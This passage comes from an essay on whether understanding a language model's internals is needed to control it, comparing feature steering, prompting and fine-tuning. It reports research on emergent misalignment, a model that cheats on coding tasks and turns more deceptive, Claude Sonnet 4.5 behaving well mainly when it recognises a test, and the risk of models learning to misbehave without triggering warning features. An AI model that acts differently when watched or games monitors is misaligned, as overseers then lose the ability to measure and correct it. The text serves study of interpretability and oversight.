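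The linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activity, was among the best at recognising a concept and among the worst at producing it. Millière and Buckner illustrate how this can happen with block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of the word. A probe can also find information that plays no part in what the model does. Even if the model uses the information, changing its activity along the direction the probe found may not produce the behaviour.

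Wu and colleagues accept that the features scored low partly because their labels were poor. A program had written the labels, and it tended to describe features in terms of single words. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed this up by matching features to the tags that people had put on posts in online forums about cooking, sports and other subjects. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. On several of the forums, features then scored about as well as LoRA had, though prompting still scored higher.

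That is an improvement, though the two tests differ. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the features that matched some tag well, whereas an engineer usually starts with a behaviour and has no guarantee that a good feature for it exists. They describe feature steering as "*controlled* damage", more useful for checking what a feature means than for running a product.

Prompting has an advantage over steering because developers train these models to follow instructions. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) adds that a prompt can be seen as a kind of steering that changes the model's activity by a different amount at each word, which a fixed direction at a fixed strength imitates only crudely. On this view, the person who writes the prompt relies on a mechanism that training built, without needing to understand it.

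### Reading a model and moving it

Control engineers have long distinguished *observability*, the ability to work out a system's state from measurements, from *controllability*, the ability to move it to a chosen state. A passenger who can see the speedometer can observe the car's speed but not control it. *Order Is Not Control* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. It counts an intervention as control only if it moves the model's answers towards the target with limited effort and without much damage elsewhere, such as empty, evasive or badly formatted replies. Until a feature, direction or circuit inside the model passes that test, it is at most a way to measure the model's state or a possible means of control.

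From their own measurements of a model, the researchers could predict whether an intervention would have an effect in about 94 per cent of cases. In some cases, adding the right instruction also corrected a faulty answer. But stronger instructions made the results worse. In one test, a combined measure of success fell from 0.91 to 0.32 when the researchers applied a stronger instruction throughout.

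Choosing the right intervention beforehand was much harder. In one set of tests, an available intervention would have helped in 104 cases that had not been used to develop the method. The selection procedure identified none of these cases. It approved none of 516 possible changes, so it may have been too cautious, and another procedure might do better. The experiments mostly used visible instructions, so they leave open how much direct changes to a model's internals could achieve. They do show a large gap between predicting how a system will respond and picking a good action, even when the same people measure the same system for both.

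### A fault that spreads

So far, methods that control a model without using knowledge of its mechanism have worked better than methods that rely on it, but they can also change behavior that nobody meant to change. Early in 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned to write insecure computer code began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called *emergent misalignment*. Researchers at OpenAI found that training on bad advice had the same effect. After they trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about car maintenance, it suggested crimes when asked for ways to make money quickly.

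In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by comparing the activity of 2.1 million features before and after the fine-tuning. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and kept the ten that had the strongest effect on misaligned answers. The leading feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and several others were associated with sarcasm. Adding the leading feature to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them.

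This suggests a mechanism. The model had learned many kinds of character from its original training texts, and some of those characters would give wrong advice. Strengthening them was an easy way to reduce the training error, but it also strengthened their other habits. Two follow-ups support and extend this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant part of a model's activity before anyone had made a misaligned version, and compared its interventions with matched random ones. This is better evidence of a cause than a pattern found afterwards. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compared each faulty model with one trained on harmless data about the same subject, so that changes due to the subject cancel out.

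Yet an engineer could have carried out the repair without knowing about persona features. Wang and colleagues took the model that had learned insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced the figure to 0.5 per cent. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour remained slightly above their original levels, and the model wrote more insecure code after training on health advice than after training on secure code.

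The features were more useful for noticing the fault. Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers into otherwise correct training data in different proportions. Misaligned answers appeared in their tests only once 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code was bad, but the leading feature's activity had already risen clearly at 5 per cent. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems. That model scored zero on the main test for misalignment, but it was more deceptive than before on other tests.

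### When the test stops working

An evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave researchers a stronger reason to look inside a model. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind recount the case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. When researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

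Engineers who relied on these tests were like the driver with the faulty speedometer. More tests of the same kind would have returned more zeros. Steering gave the engineers a less misleading measurement, though it did not show them how to make the model behave better.

Steering can disturb a model in unintended ways, and some of the bad behaviour behind the 8 per cent figure may have come from that disturbance. Researchers can check this by subtracting unrelated directions of the same size and seeing whether the rate rises as much.

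Nanda and colleagues see the case as an example of what their field should do. In their "pragmatic" approach, researchers start with a concrete problem, try simple methods first, and judge a method by whether it solves a measurable task connected to safety. Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders by how accurately these reproduced a model's activity, and they now think they learned little from that measure. For example, they had expected a classifier built on readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. They credit the field's successes to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding".

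Nanda (2025), who leads the team, pointed out in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods in the Sonnet case. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

Others think the team has drawn the wrong lesson. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects to judging research by whether it improves a chosen metric. A commenter on the team's own post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and would have achieved less if they had considered only work that would be useful within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The dispute is partly about how long to wait for results. *AxBench* tests methods based on current knowledge of networks,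 so it can't show how much a much better theory would help people control them.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Defenders of the textbook's argument can say, with considerable justification, that nobody in these experiments understood the model well enough for a proper test. The sparse autoencoders that Marks and colleagues used left 1 to 15 per cent of the variation in the model's activity unexplained, and features came close to LoRA once Jørgensen and Hansen had selected and labelled them better and tuned the strength for each one. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), more specialised autoencoders raised accuracy for the worst group in the biography test from 76.0 to 88.5 per cent. That figure overstates the gain, because the program used the balanced data to choose which features to remove, whereas Marks and colleagues had relied on their own judgement.

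The reply defends the claim that understanding *helps* with control, but not the claim that control *requires* it. If nobody understood Gemma-2-9B, then everyone who steered it with a written instruction did so without understanding it, and by the textbook's reasoning they should have failed.

A fairer test of whether understanding helps would use networks that someone does understand, such as small models built around known circuits. Yin and colleagues used models of this kind, built by other researchers, to check whether their method finds the right circuit. It recovered the circuits with about three errors each on average. But nobody in these studies gave one group of engineers the true circuit and another group only the model's outputs, then asked both to change the same behaviour.

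Defenders can also argue that these contests were about the wrong kind of problem. Prompts and training examples work when someone can name the behaviour they want and recognise it when it appears, and both are easy when the behaviour is mentioning a bridge. If a fault has never shown in a model's behaviour, nobody knows what to ask for or which examples to collect, and a feedback rule has no error to reduce. Amodei had this kind of fault in mind when he compared interpretability to a medical scan.

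The evidence is promising but thin. Wang and colleagues knew what fault they were looking for, had questions that reliably brought it out, and compared two versions of a model that differed only by a short course of training. They call this a relatively easy case. In another test, they didn't use the questions and looked only at which features had become more active on the training data. The four most important features still ranked in the top 100 of 2.1 million, few enough for a person to review. But they don't know whether someone without the questions could have told which of the 100 mattered.

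If such warnings prove reliable, engineers will be tempted to train models not to trigger them. A model trained this way might learn to misbehave without activating the warning feature. The feature would then become a poor guide to misbehaviour, just as the number of windows in a house became a poor guide to wealth after windows were taxed.
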